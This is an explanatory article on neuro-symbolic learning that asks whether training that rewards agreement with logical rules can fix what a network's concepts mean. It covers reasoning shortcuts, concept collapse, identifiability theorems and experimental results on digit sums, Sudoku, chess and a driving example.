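# Can Logical Consistency Fix What a Neural Network's Concepts Mean?

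## Concepts, rules and training that rewards agreement between them

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which derives conclusions from explicit rules. In one common design, a network takes input such as a photograph and predicts a few named properties, like "red light" or "pedestrian". Fixed rules then turn those properties into a decision. Training usually corrects the network only when the decision is wrong or the predicted properties break the rules. Nobody tells the network which photographs contain a red light. Researchers disagree about whether such training can make the "red light" output mean what its name suggests, and about what else would be needed.

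The named properties are the *concepts*, the final answer is the *label*, and the rules that connect them are the *background knowledge*. The part of the network that predicts concepts from the input is the *concept extractor*.

### A network followed by rules

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the design with a simplified driving task. The concept extractor takes a dashcam image and outputs a probability for each of three concepts: green light, red light and pedestrian. The background knowledge is a single rule that the car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the extractor gives 0.9 to red light and 0.2 to pedestrian. If the two are independent, the chance that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the rule yields "stop" with probability 0.92.

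People like this arrangement because the stopping rule takes one line to write in terms of pedestrians and lights, whereas nobody could write it in terms of pixels. The network handles the pixels, and an engineer or a regulator can read the rule. The extractor may also work with other rules, since a network that recognises pedestrians for one rule should recognise them for another.

Concepts usually come without labels, mostly because labeling them is expensive. A log of what the driver did may supply the label "stop", but somebody has to mark every pedestrian and traffic light in the images by hand. Sometimes no correct labels are available at all. *Bridging Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning by Abductive Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2019) takes as its model Charles Bowditch's decipherment of a Mayan calendar inscription. Bowditch had no list of correct readings to check his guesses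 against.

The concepts are therefore latent: the training data contain inputs and labels, but no annotations for the concepts that connect them. The concepts' names can mislead, because training alone determines which images activate the network output called `red_light`. In an ordinary logic program, such a name is a reminder for the programmer, who also decides which facts it covers.

### Four ways to reward agreement

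A *consistency objective* is any training loss or score that rewards concept predictions for agreeing with the background knowledge. Four are the most common in the literature. In the formulas below, $x$ is an input, $y$ is its label, $K$ is the background knowledge, and $c$ is a concept vector, which holds one value for each concept. The extractor supplies $p(c \mid x)$, the probability of that vector given the input. $(c,y) \models K$ means that the concepts and the label together satisfy the rules, and $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

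**Label likelihood.** Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, built a programming language in which a neural network supplies the probabilities of basic facts and a logic program does the rest. In simplified form, it computes the probability of a label as

$$p(y \mid x; K) = \sum_{c} \mathbb{1}\{(c,y) \models K\}\; p(c \mid x).$$

It adds up the probabilities of all concept vectors that are consistent with the label, and training increases the logarithm of that total. (Rules that allow several labels for the same concept vector also require a normalising constant.) Their best-known experiment used pairs of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with only the sum of each pair as the label. For a pair with sum 5, the total is the combined probability of 0+5, 1+4, 2+3, 3+2, 4+1 and 5+0. The digit classifier never receives labels for individual digits.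 Manhaeve and colleagues acknowledged this, calling its output a latent representation, but still expected to reuse the classifier for arbitrary tasks with digits.

**Semantic loss.** Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, wanted a penalty that one could add to any existing loss. For a network that predicts concepts, it takes the form

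$$\mathrm{SL} = -\log \sum_{c} \mathbb{1}\{(c,y) \models K\}\; p(c \mid x),$$

and measures how surprising it would be to draw concepts from the network's probabilities and find that they satisfy the rules. The driving image above costs −log 0.92, about 0.08, if its label is "stop", and about 2.5 if its label is "go". The sum is the same one that DeepProbLog uses. The difference lies in its role: the semantic loss enters training with a chosen weight, next to an ordinary loss on the labels, and at test time the network predicts without consulting the rules. Logically equivalent ways of writing a rule always give the same loss.

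Xu and colleagues tested semantic loss on MNIST using only the rule that every image belongs to exactly one class. With 100 labelled images and the rest unlabelled, it raised accuracy from the baseline network's 78.5% to 98.4%. The rule alone could not have tied the classes to the right digits, because a network that called every image a 7 with full confidence would satisfy it perfectly. The labelled images tied the classes to their names, and the rule helped extend those names to the unlabelled images.

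**Fuzzy satisfaction.** Logic Tensor Networks, which Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, describe in full, replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. In the usual configuration "not $a$" becomes $1-a$, "$a$ and $b$" becomes $ab$, "$a$ or $b$" becomes $a+b-ab$, and "if $a$ then $b$" becomes $1-a+ab$. Translating all of $K$ in this way gives a function $\mathcal{T}_K$ that scores how far the predictions satisfy the rules, and training over a dataset $D$ minimises

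$$1 - \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathcal{T}_K\big(p(C \mid x),\, y\big),$$

which is the average shortfall from full satisfaction. For the driving image, "pedestrian or red light" scores 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.92, the same as the probability. The match does not hold in general, because fuzzy scores depend on wording. "Red light and red light" scores 0.81, although it is logically the same claim as "red light", which scores 0.9.

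**Pseudo-labels.** Abductive learning, the method of Dai and colleagues, works backwards from the label. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) separates the process into two steps: collect all concept vectors that would explain the label under the rules, then select the one that best fits the network's current prediction. If $\bar{c}$ is the current prediction and $d$ a measure of distance, the selected vector is

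$$\hat{c} = \arg\min_{c'} d(\bar{c}, c') \quad \text{subject to} \quad (c', y) \models K,$$

and the network then trains on $\hat{c}$ as if it were the true answer, by maximising $\log p(\hat{c} \mid x)$. Take images of a 3 and a 2 with the label 5, and suppose the network reads them as 3 and 4. Changing one digit is enough to repair the sum, and there are two ways to do it: 3 and 2, which is right, or 1 and 4, which is wrong. If $d$ counts changed digits, the two are tied.

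Bowditch faced the same kind of choice. He substituted numbers for the unknown glyphs, calculated the dates those numbers implied in two other Mayan calendars, and settled on the reading where guess and calculation agreed. But he had more than the arithmetic to go on. He already knew some of the numerals, and his guesses for the others were numbers that looked similar. Dai and colleagues kept something of this by limiting how many of the network's predictions each round of revision may change. Without a limit, they noted, the logic would do all the learning and lose its link to the images. (Their system also learned part of the rules, an unknown operation on binary digits. Most later work on wrong concepts keeps the rules fixed.)

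The four methods are more similar than they appear. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) analyses a version of abductive learning that weights all the explanations by their probability instead of picking one. In its model, with yes-or-no concepts and fixed features, each update descends a rescaled version of the semantic loss. DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and this form of abductive learning are therefore all based on the same sum over consistent concept vectors.

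None of the four formulas contains the true concepts. Suppose the extractor is fully confident in one concept vector per image, and each vector gives the correct label. Then, even if the concepts are wrong, the label likelihood is 1, the semantic loss is 0, the fuzzy score is 1, and abductive learning makes no revisions.

### Two sums and sixty readings

A small example from Marconato and colleagues shows how many interpretations this can leave open. The training set consists of two sums of handwritten digits, 4+5=9 and 3+2=5. The extractor reads each image separately and gives all images of the same digit the same value from 0 to 9. Addition is built in, so training only has to determine which value each of the four shapes stands for.

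The images of 4 and 5 can take any of the 10 pairs of values that add up to 9, and the images of 3 and 2 can take any of the 6 pairs that add up to 5. The two choices are independent, so 10 × 6 = 60 assignments fit the training data perfectly, and only one of them is the intended one. One of the other 59 is 2→4, 3→1, 4→3, 5→6. With this assignment, the network reads 4+5 as 3+6 and answers 9, and it reads 3+2 as 1+4 and answers 5.

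Each of those 59 assignments is a *reasoning shortcut*, a wrong grounding that still satisfies the rules and gives the right labels. *Grounding* means the relation between a concept's symbol and the inputs it responds to. Detecting a shortcut requires two scores. *Label accuracy* is the share of final answers that are correct, and *concept accuracy* is the share of concept values that are correct. The table compares four of the 60 assignments, assuming both sums appear equally often.

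| Reading of 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4+5 becomes | 3+2 becomes | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5 (intended) | 4+5 = 9 | 3+2 = 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 2, 3, 5, 4 | 5+4 = 9 | 3+2 = 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 4, 1, 3, 6 | 3+6 = 9 | 1+4 = 5 | 100% | 0% |
| 4, 1, 5, 4 | 5+4 = 9 | 1+4 = 5 | 100% | 0% |

In 45 of the 60, every digit is wrong, and in another 14, half of the digits are wrong.

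The last row of the table also maps both 2 and 5 to 4. This defect is called *collapse*, and it occurs when the grounding maps several true values to one predicted value. Marconato and colleagues measure it as $1 - p/m$, where $m$ is the number of possible values and $p$ is the number that the extractor actually uses. Counting only the four digits in this example, the last row uses three values, so its collapse is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. Collapse can be detected because it loses information. No later step could tell from the value 4 whether the image showed a 2 or a 5. But collapse is a poor test for shortcuts in general, because 35 of the 59 wrong assignments keep all four digits distinct and give them the wrong values.

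Adding two sums to the data removes all 59 shortcuts in this example, without anyone labelling individual digits. The first, 5+5=10, forces the model to read the image of 5 as 5, because both images must take the same value. The second, 5+3=8, forces it to read the image of 3 as 3. The original sums then force the correct readings of 4 and 2.

But this result depends on having the right two examples and an extractor that reads each image separately. An extractor that reads both images together could read 5+5 as 3+7 and still get the sum right. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) shows the same difference for the full addition task, which includes all hundred pairs of digits. The doubles (0+0, 1+1 and so on) fix every digit if the extractor reads the images separately, but a great many shortcuts remain if it reads them together.

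Researchers have built test sets around this gap. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) describes one that uses the digits 0 to 4 and trains on 0+0=0, 0+1=1, 2+3=5 and 2+4=6. The first two sums determine how the model must read 0 and 1. Because only five values are available, the other two sums allow it to read 2 as 2, 3 or 4, and that choice determines how it reads 3 and 4. Three solutions therefore fit the training sums perfectly, and two of them are shortcuts. The shortcuts give wrong answers on some sums outside the training set. For example, a model that reads 2 as 4 must read 3 as 1, so it computes 1+3 as 2.

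### What counts as the right meaning

This research uses a modest definition of meaning, in which a concept has the meaning of its name if the extractor outputs the concept's true value on every input. Marconato and colleagues express this through the map from true concept values to predicted ones. The grounding is correct when the map is the identity, sending 2 to 2 and "pedestrian" to "pedestrian". The definition depends only on outputs, so two extractors with the same outputs on all inputs count as having the same concepts. It also requires every concept to have a true value for every image, which is reasonable for clear digits but less so for many words people care about. The vocabulary comes from the symbol grounding problem, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's question of how symbols connect to the things they stand for.

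A wrong grounding is harmless for some purposes. If someone only wants correct answers to the kinds of sums in the training data, any of the sixty assignments will do. But a wrong grounding causes problems when people use the concepts themselves, and the driving task shows three ways they do this.

Concepts with the wrong meanings affect explanations most directly. Suppose the extractor has swapped pedestrians and red lights. The car correctly stops for a pedestrian, but the system reports a red light as the reason. A person checking the system would find a correct action and a plausible explanation, even though there was no red light in the scene.

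In formal verification, engineers use automated reasoning to prove that a network has some property, for instance that the car it controls always stops when there is a pedestrian. Camera images don't include a mathematical definition of "pedestrian", so engineers use a trained concept extractor to supply one. If that extractor responds to red lights instead, the proof may be valid without showing that the car stops for people.

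Reusing the extractor can be worse, because the error then affects the decision. Marconato and colleagues imagine using the same extractor in an ambulance, with a new rule that permits crossing red lights in an emergency. Swapping pedestrians and red lights made no difference under the old rule, which treats them alike. Under the new rule, the ambulance drives on when there are pedestrians in front of it, because the extractor labels them as red lights.

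The driving case is also harder to repair than the two sums. Every combination of lights and pedestrians gives the same action before and after the swap, so more images with stop-or-go labels could not expose it. Repairing it requires changing either the rules or the kind of information used in training.

There are broadly four positions on what follows. The first is that rules can fix what concepts mean if every symbol plays a different enough role in them and the examples bring out those differences, as the two extra sums did for the digits. The second is that agreement with rules leaves meaning open, because wrong groundings often satisfy the same rules just as well and the objective doesn't score the right one any higher. The third is that rules do leave meaning open, but the missing information may come from the inputs, either from how they cluster or from a few labelled examples of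 each concept. The fourth is that a model should report which concepts its rules and data leave ambiguous, so that people can decide what those concepts should mean.

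## The view that rules can fix meaning when every symbol has a different role

The optimistic view takes inspiration from Bowditch's decipherment because he used arithmetic to reject the reading he expected. *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2018), which introduced abductive learning, recounts the episode. Bowditch first read one numeral as a 9, but this was inconsistent with the dates on the tablet, so he settled on 1. Although a 1 was very unusual in that position, later passages on the same tablet supported the reading.

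The optimists claim that rules can fix a concept's meaning only if the concept is *identifiable*. This means that the rules, the data and the permitted networks determine it uniquely, given unlimited data.

### Predict, correct, retrain

Dai and colleagues gave their system images of handwritten equations, each marked only as correct or incorrect. The system had rules for the form of an equation, X+Y=Z, and for calculating digit by digit with carrying. It had no labels for the individual symbols and had to learn which operation "+" stood for. It worked through samples of five to ten equations, repeating three steps.

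First, the network predicts a symbol for every image. An untrained network might label all five images in an equation as 1, which gives 11111.

Next, the system looks for the nearest correction that obeys the rules. No operation turns 11111 into an equation, so a search procedure blanks out at most two symbols and a logic program tries to fill the gaps. Blanking and filling the second and fourth symbols can give 1+1=1, which is a valid equation if the unknown operation turns 1 and 1 into 1. The search gives priority to corrections that make the most equations in the sample consistent with one another.

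Finally, the network trains on the corrected symbols as if a person had supplied them. The operation in this example is wrong for ordinary binary addition, where 1 and 1 make 10. But the labels "+" and "=" are right, because a five-symbol equation has no other place for them. The network then reads the next sample a little better, which improves the corrections.

After training on equations of five to eight symbols, the system judged equations of up to 26 symbols with more than 80% accuracy. Two purely neural systems fell towards chance on the long equations, even though they had trained on equations of that length. The network's accuracy on individual symbols also rose during training, although it received no labels for them.

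However, this experiment isn't a clean test of meaning, because the system could choose the operation. The published program treats 0 and 1 alike except in the operation itself, so one could swap the two names everywhere, rewrite the operation to match, and still pass every check.

A random network's predictions are worthless, so at first the "nearest" correction is in effect a random pick from the valid ones. Tao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Deciphering Raw Data in Neuro-Symbolic Learning with Provable Guarantees*, showed that even random corrections can carry information, which allows the loop to get started. In one of their examples, the third of three images is the logical "and" of the first two, so the valid readings are 000, 010, 100 and 111. Suppose all four are equally common, and the system labels each triple of images with one of them at random. The third image then gets the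 label 0 three times out of four, and the other two get it half the time. Images of 0 are in third place three sevenths of the time, and images of 1 only one fifth of the time, so images of 0 get the label 0 about 61% of the time, and images of 1 get it 55% of the time. The gap is small, but a classifier trained on many examples can learn from it.

Tao and colleagues turned this into a test that one can run before training. It uses a table with a row for each value and a column for each position, and each cell records how often that value occurs at that position. If no row is a weighted sum of the others, the positions contain enough information to recover the true values. Filling in the table requires knowing how common each valid reading is, and they call this knowledge "indispensable".

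### Why repeated items expose a wrong reading

Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, gave the optimistic view its best-known theorem. In their setting, each training example consists of $k$ items, such as digit images, drawn independently from the same source. One classifier reads every item separately, and a known rule $\sigma$ turns the $k$ true values into a label. The rule is *k-unambiguous* if inputs that repeat a single value always reveal which value it is:

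$$\sigma(a,a,\dots,a) \neq \sigma(b,b,\dots,b) \quad \text{whenever } a \neq b.$$

Addition passes the test because adding a digit to itself gives a different sum for each digit, as with 4+4 and 9+9. Multiplication also passes. Exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match, fails because 0,0 and 1,1 both give 0. A classifier that swaps 0 and 1 therefore predicts every label correctly even though it gets every concept wrong.

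The proof is short. Let $e_{ab}$ be the probability that a random item has the true value $a$ and the classifier reads it as $b$. The concept error $R_C$ is the sum of these probabilities over all pairs of different values. Because the items are independent, all $k$ of them have the value $a$ and get the reading $b$ with probability $e_{ab}^k$. Under k-unambiguity this always produces a wrong label, so the label error $R_L$ is at least the sum of the $e_{ab}^k$. With $m$ possible values there are $m(m-1)$ kinds of confusion. For a given total, the sum of the $k$-th powers is smallest when the errors are spread evenly over all of them. This gives

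$$R_L \;\ge\; \sum_{a\neq b} e_{ab}^{\,k} \;\ge\; \frac{R_C^{\,k}}{(m(m-1))^{k-1}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R_C \;\le\; \Big((m(m-1))^{k-1}\,R_L\Big)^{1/k}.$$

Suppose a classifier misclassifies half of all 4s as 9s, and a tenth of all images are 4s. Then $e_{49}$ is 0.05. One pair in 400 consists of two 4s that are both classified as 9s, giving a sum of 18 where the label is 8. If the label error is exactly zero, the concept error must therefore be zero too.

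The bound is weak when a few label errors remain. For sums of two digits it is $\sqrt{90 R_L}$, so a label error of 1% allows a concept error of up to 95%. But addition has a second useful property, which is that changing one digit always changes the sum. Wang and colleagues call this 1-unambiguity. The label is therefore wrong whenever the classifier misreads exactly one of the two digits, which happens with probability $2R_C(1-R_C)$. If the label error is 1%, the concept error must be either below about 0.5% or above about 99.5%. The first bound rules out the higher range, so a network that gets 99% of its sums right must read more than 99% of its digits correctly. Multiplication lacks this property, since 0×1 and 0×2 are equal, and its guarantee is weaker.

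The experiments fit the theory. Wang and colleagues trained digit classifiers to more than 98% accuracy when the labels were weighted sums of up to ten digits and the weights were known. They also proved a version of the theory for partly unknown rules, and tested it on weighted sums of two digits with unknown weights. DeepProbLog reached 96% accuracy from 4,000 such sums, compared with 93% for an ordinary classifier trained on 4,000 directly labelled samples. Abductive learning reached 9%, about the same as guessing, so a method can fail even when the rule permits learning.

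The most important assumption is that one shared extractor reads each item separately. If it misreads a 4 in one sum, it must misread the same image in every other sum, and some of those sums will come out wrong. Wang and colleagues describe how this can fail with two classifiers, one for each position. If the first image is always a 1 and the second always a 7, the classifiers can read them as 7 and 1 and still get every sum right. Their theorem for several classifiers therefore adds the condition that none is completely wrong. An extractor that reads both images together can misread them in even more ways and still get the sum right, as with the 5+5 that became 3+7.

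Separate reading is easy to arrange for digits, letters or chess pieces, because a programmer can cut the image into parts and apply the same network to each. It is harder in a driving scene, where "pedestrian" and "red light" are different questions about the same image.

Independent drawing matters because it guarantees repeats. A digit that makes up 10% of the images will fill both places in about 1% of the pairs. The training set with only 4+5 and 3+2 had no repeats, so the theorem didn't apply to it. Some tasks never have repeats. For example, no number can occur twice in a strictly increasing sequence.

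### One solution or several

He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, object to the theorem because repeated items are often not a valid input. They replace the requirement about repeats with a more general one. Suppose the network already sorts images into clusters, with exactly one cluster for each value. The remaining problem is to give each cluster a different name so that every training example obeys the rules. He and Li proved that a task is *learnable*, meaning that enough data will make the concept error as low as one likes, if and only if this problem has exactly one solution. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) similarly calls a problem shortcut-free if the intended mapping is the only one that satisfies the constraints.

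When the label is the full sum or product of two digits, only one way of reading the digits fits all the labels. When the label is only the last digit of the sum, two ways fit. A network could read every digit as five more than it is, going back to 0 after 9. The sum then either changes by 10 or stays the same, so its last digit doesn't change. For example, 2+2 and 7+7 both end in 4, and 2+3 and 7+8 both end in 5. The network would misread every digit, and no amount of further data of this kind would reveal it.

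When the puzzle has several solutions, He and Li let $d$ be the number of values whose names differ between solutions. If there are $L$ values in total, the average concept error in the long run is at most $d/L$. For example, when the label is the remainder after dividing the sum of digits by 9, only the digits 0 and 9 are interchangeable, so the limit is 2/10, or 20%.

Two rules that each leave every digit's meaning open can fix all ten when combined. He and Li combined a task that gives the remainder of the sum after division by 3 with one that gives the remainder after division by 4. Together, these give the remainder after division by 12. The combined rule isn't k-unambiguous, because 0+0 and 6+6 both leave 0, so adding a digit to itself can't separate 0 from 6. But 4 is the only digit that leaves 8 when added to itself, which fixes 4. Adding 4 to each of the other digits then fixes them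 too, because each sum leaves a different remainder. For example, 4+0 leaves 4 and 4+6 leaves 10. Combining the remainders after division by 2 and 3 fixes only 4 and 5, and leaves the digits within each of the pairs 0 and 6, 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 interchangeable. He and Li trained networks on both combinations, and the results matched the theory.

The two theorems have different requirements because they make different assumptions about the data. Wang and colleagues wanted a guarantee for every distribution of items, including one in which the same image appears repeatedly and the repeats are the only evidence. He and Li assume that every possible combination has some minimum probability, so all of them eventually appear. With a hundred equally likely pairs of digits, their formula requires about 920 sums to bring the concept error below 1%. That is very little data, but it covers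 only the naming of the clusters. The clusters came from pretraining, a separate source of information.

### Learning from rules without any labels

In the usual addition task, some labels nearly identify the digits, since a sum of 0 means 0+0 and a sum of 18 means 9+9. In *Verification Learning*, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without labels. Their version of 9+8=17 is four unlabelled images, including two for the answer. The system can rely only on the fact that each row of images forms a correct equation. This makes the problem much harder, because the only wrong reading that fits the label 17 is 8+9, while without the label any of the other 99 correct one-digit equations would fit.

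The method resembles the abductive loop, except that a program which checks whether a reading obeys the rules takes the place of reasoning back from a label. If $V(c)$ is the result of that check, the system trains on

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c}\ \mathrm{Score}(c) \quad\text{subject to}\quad V(c) = \text{true},$$

the best-scoring valid reading. Checking all 10,000 readings of four images would be slow, and the number grows exponentially with length. Jia and colleagues go through the readings from the highest score down and stop at the first valid one. They rank the symbols for each image by probability and start with the top choice for every image. Each reading after that differs from an earlier one by a single step down the ranking for one image, so the program only needs to keep a sorted list of such steps.

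Suppose a network reading images of the equation 3+4=07 identifies three of the digits with high confidence but gives the second a probability of 0.5 of being 9 and 0.4 of being 4. Its most probable reading, 3+9=07, fails the check. The change that lowers the score least replaces the 9 with a 4, which multiplies the score by 0.4/0.5. The result, 3+4=07, passes, and the network trains on it. Jia and colleagues tested two kinds of score. One is the product of the network's probabilities. The other favors readings that keep as many of the network's predictions as possible and uses the probabilities to break ties.

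An obvious way to cheat remains. A network that calls every image 0 reads every equation as 0+0=00, which is correct arithmetic. This is the collapse of the previous section in its most extreme form, and the search would never correct it. Jia and colleagues prevent it by adjusting the network's outputs to match an assumed share $P_j$ for each symbol $j$. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability that image $i$ shows symbol $j$, and there are $l$ images, the adjusted score is

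$$p'_{ij} = P_j \cdot \frac{p_{ij}}{\frac{1}{l}\sum_{h=1}^{l} p_{hj}}.$$

The fraction compares the network's probability for a digit on one image with its average probability for that digit across all images. Suppose the network gives 0 a probability of 0.91 and every other digit 0.01, whatever the image. If each digit has an assumed share of 10%, every adjusted score becomes 0.1 and the preference for 0 disappears. An image now scores highly for 0 only if the network gives 0 a higher probability on that image than it does on average. Jia and colleagues suggest using the true shares when they are known and equal shares otherwise.

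### Sudoku and interchangeable symbols

Jia and colleagues also worked out which tasks this method can solve. They look at the symmetries of the rules. A *symmetry of the rules* is a relabelling of the symbols that turns every valid solution into another valid solution. The *orbit* of a symbol is the set of symbols that such relabellings can turn it into. A symbol with an orbit of one has a role of its own, while symbols in the same orbit are interchangeable. If $P_s$ is the share of symbol $s$ and $O_s$ its orbit, the error that the rules can't prevent is at most

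$$R_{\text{task}} = \sum_{s} \mathbb{1}\{|O_s| > 1\}\; P_s.$$

Their theorem bounds the total error by the sum of this number, the training error after the best possible relabelling, and terms that shrink as the amount of data grows.

Sudoku is the clearest failure. Its rules require nine different symbols in every row, column and box, and nothing more. Swap all the 1s and 9s in a solved grid and it's still a solved grid. The same holds for all 9! = 362,880 ways to rename the digits, because the rules only ask whether two cells are equal or different. Nothing in them makes 9 larger than 1, and letters or colours would work just as well. All nine digits form a single orbit, so $R_{\text{task}}$ is 100%, and a network could solve every puzzle while getting every digit wrong. If it ended up with a random renaming, it would get one digit in nine right on average. (Jia and colleagues give a formula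 for the "average error" that yields 1/9 for Sudoku and 1 for addition. It must be the average accuracy.)

In arithmetic addition, every digit has a different role. Only 0 fits an equation made of one repeated symbol, 0+0=00, and 1 is the only other digit that appears in the tens place of an answer. Once 0 and 1 are known, 1+1=02 identifies 2, 1+2=03 identifies 3, and so on up to 9. Any renaming of the digits would therefore break at least one equation, so $R_{\text{task}}$ is zero.

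But a symmetry is a one-to-one renaming, so counting orbits doesn't detect collapse. Even partial collapse can be a problem, as in a chess task where the system must identify pieces at known positions using the rule that at least one of them attacks another. A queen attacks every square that a rook or bishop would attack from the same place, so reading a rook as a queen never breaks the rule. Reading a queen as a rook can break it, so the two pieces aren't interchangeable and the queen has an orbit of its own. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that such a task would be unsolvable from the rules alone, and they use the known proportion of each type of piece to tell them apart.

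### How much the assumed shares contribute

Jia and colleagues tested the method on four tasks: equations, chess, strictly increasing sequences of numbers, and strings such as *aabbcc*, in which each character appears equally often and in a fixed order. The table gives the lowest and highest concept accuracy for each task. For comparison, they gave DeepProbLog and other existing methods a yes-or-no label for whether a sequence obeyed the rules.

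| Task | Sizes tested | Verification Learning, probability score | Verification Learning, fewest changes first | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | bases 2 to 10 | 41.4–100% | 48.8–100% | 21.5–53.5% |
| Sorting | 4 to 8 numbers | 68.9–98.2% | 97.0–98.8% | 39.4–97.1% |
| String matching | 6 to 10 characters | 42.5–97.4% | 66.3–98.2% | 10.3–16.7% |
| Chess | 2 to 6 piece types | 95.2–100% | 95.2–100% | 15.7–49.5% |

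The best results are remarkable for a system without labels. In base 10, the version with the probability score recognised 98.3% of the digits, and training took about two minutes, compared with almost twelve hours for DeepProbLog. But the system was unreliable, as the same version recognised only 41.4% of the digits in base 3, and the other version recognised only 48.8% in base 10.

It is hard to tell how much of this success comes from the rules, because all four variants that Jia and colleagues compared adjust the outputs to match the assumed shares. A direct test would be to switch off the adjustment and keep everything else the same. The other methods don't use this adjustment, and the way they fail offers indirect evidence.

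They also mostly appear to have collapsed. If the two digits being added are random, a network that calls every image 0 gets $(b+7)/(8b)$ of the symbols right in base $b$, which is 21.3% in base 10 and 41.7% in base 3. DeepProbLog scored 21.5% and 40.4%. The failed base-3 run of Verification Learning scored 41.4%, which also fits, so the adjustment doesn't always prevent collapse. In string matching, a string of one repeated character passes the check, and most of the other methods scored almost exactly what a network would by always naming the same character, such as 16.7% with six characters and 10% with ten.

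Some methods avoid collapse without the adjustment. One form of abductive learning, which weights the possible corrections by confidence, reached 99.5% in base 3, and another reached 98.3% in base 4. In sorting, the rule forbids collapse because the numbers must strictly increase and so can't repeat. On this task, DeepProbLog reached 96–97% on sequences of four to six numbers, about as good as Verification Learning, but fell below 50% on longer ones. Rules that exclude collapse can apparently produce most of the accuracy by themselves.

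How often each digit appears can't by itself explain the success in addition either. In one-digit sums with answers written as two digits, 0 makes up 21.25% of the digits and 1 makes up 18.75%, because only they appear in the tens place. The other eight digits make up 7.5% each. Someone who knew only these percentages could pick out 0 and 1 but would have to guess the rest, for an average accuracy of 47.5%. The increase from 47.5% to 98.3% must come from the rules, along with the network's ability to group similar images.

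In chess, by contrast, the rules should sometimes fail, and we can predict where because Jia and colleagues added the piece types in alphabetical order. Say that one piece covers another if it attacks every square the other would attack. The bishop and the king both cover the pawn, and the queen covers every other piece except the knight. The table shows the accuracy we would expect if a network misread every covered piece and all types were equally common, alongside the results for the confidence-weighted form of abductive learning.

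| Piece types | Types that no other piece covers | Expected accuracy | Weighted abductive learning | Verification Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop, king | both | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| + knight | all three | 100% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| + pawn | bishop, king, knight | 75% | 76.0% | 98.0% |
| + queen | knight, queen | 40% | 38.3% | 95.7% |
| + rook | knight, queen | 33% | 34.4% | 95.2% |

The close match at every step suggests that the rules fix the pieces with unique attacks, and that the assumed shares account for most of the gap between 34% and 95%. This isn't proof, because the two methods also search differently.

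Researchers can easily find the shares for a dataset they built themselves, for example by calculating how often each digit occurs in random sums or counting the chess pieces they placed. For dashcam images, somebody would usually have to check a sample for pedestrians, which means labelling some of the concepts after all.

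## The view that agreement with rules leaves meaning open

Emanuele Marconato, Stefano Teso, Andrea Passerini, Antonio Vergari and their colleagues accept that rules can sometimes fix what a concept means. But they argue that the tasks people build seldom have rules strict enough to do this, and that you can't tell from a network's score on the labels when the rules are too loose. The mathematics is short, and most of it can be explained using only the driving rule.

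### One rule for cars and another for ambulances

A network can obey the rule that a car must stop for pedestrians and red lights while swapping the two concepts, as the first section showed, or merging them. Marconato and colleagues describe a network whose `red_light` output responds to both red lights and pedestrians. Even if its `pedestrian` output never responds to anything, the car still stops exactly when the rule requires.

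The table shows how each version of the concepts would work in the ambulance, which may cross a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians.

| In the scene | Ordinary driving, all versions | Emergency, correct concepts | Emergency, swapped concepts | Emergency, merged concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | go | go | go |
| Red light only | stop | go | stop | go |
| Pedestrian only | stop | stop | go | go |
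| Both | stop | stop | stop | go |

The swapped concepts also make the ambulance wait at a red light when nobody is around. With the merged concepts, it never stops in an emergency.

Training on a further task may not fix the problem. If engineers add the concept "stop sign" and a rule that the car must stop at one, the new concept has the same consequence as the old ones. Marconato and colleagues warn that the network may then treat stop signs and red lights as the same thing.

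*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with colours. A network has to judge whether two objects have the same colour. It first sees only gray and red objects, and later only green and blue ones. It can solve both tasks with two colour concepts instead of four, for instance by putting gray with green and red with blue. This causes no errors until the network has to compare a gray object with a green one, which it will judge to be the same colour.

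### Why more data does not help

The general argument takes a few lines. Assume that every image $x$ has one true concept vector $g(x)$, and that the rules assign one label $\beta(c)$ to every concept vector $c$. An extractor $f$ that is fully confident in one vector per image reaches the highest possible likelihood exactly when

$$\beta(f(x)) = \beta(g(x)) \quad \text{for every image } x \text{ in the data.}$$

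Suppose two different vectors $a$ and $b$ have the same label. In the driving task, $a$ could be "pedestrian, no red light" and $b$ "red light, no pedestrian". Define an extractor that exchanges them:

$$f'(x) = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } g(x)=a \\ a & \text{if } g(x)=b \\ g(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Since $\beta(a)=\beta(b)$, this extractor gives the right label on every image, so its likelihood equals that of the correct extractor. The concepts are therefore not identifiable, and more images would not help, because both extractors give the same label on every possible image. In ordinary classification, by contrast, more data will eventually include an example that a wrong classifier mislabels.

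The argument fails if every label has only one concept vector, because then there are no two vectors $a$ and $b$ to exchange. That requires as many labels as there are concept vectors. Ten yes-or-no concepts would need 1,024 labels, but the simplified driving task has two.

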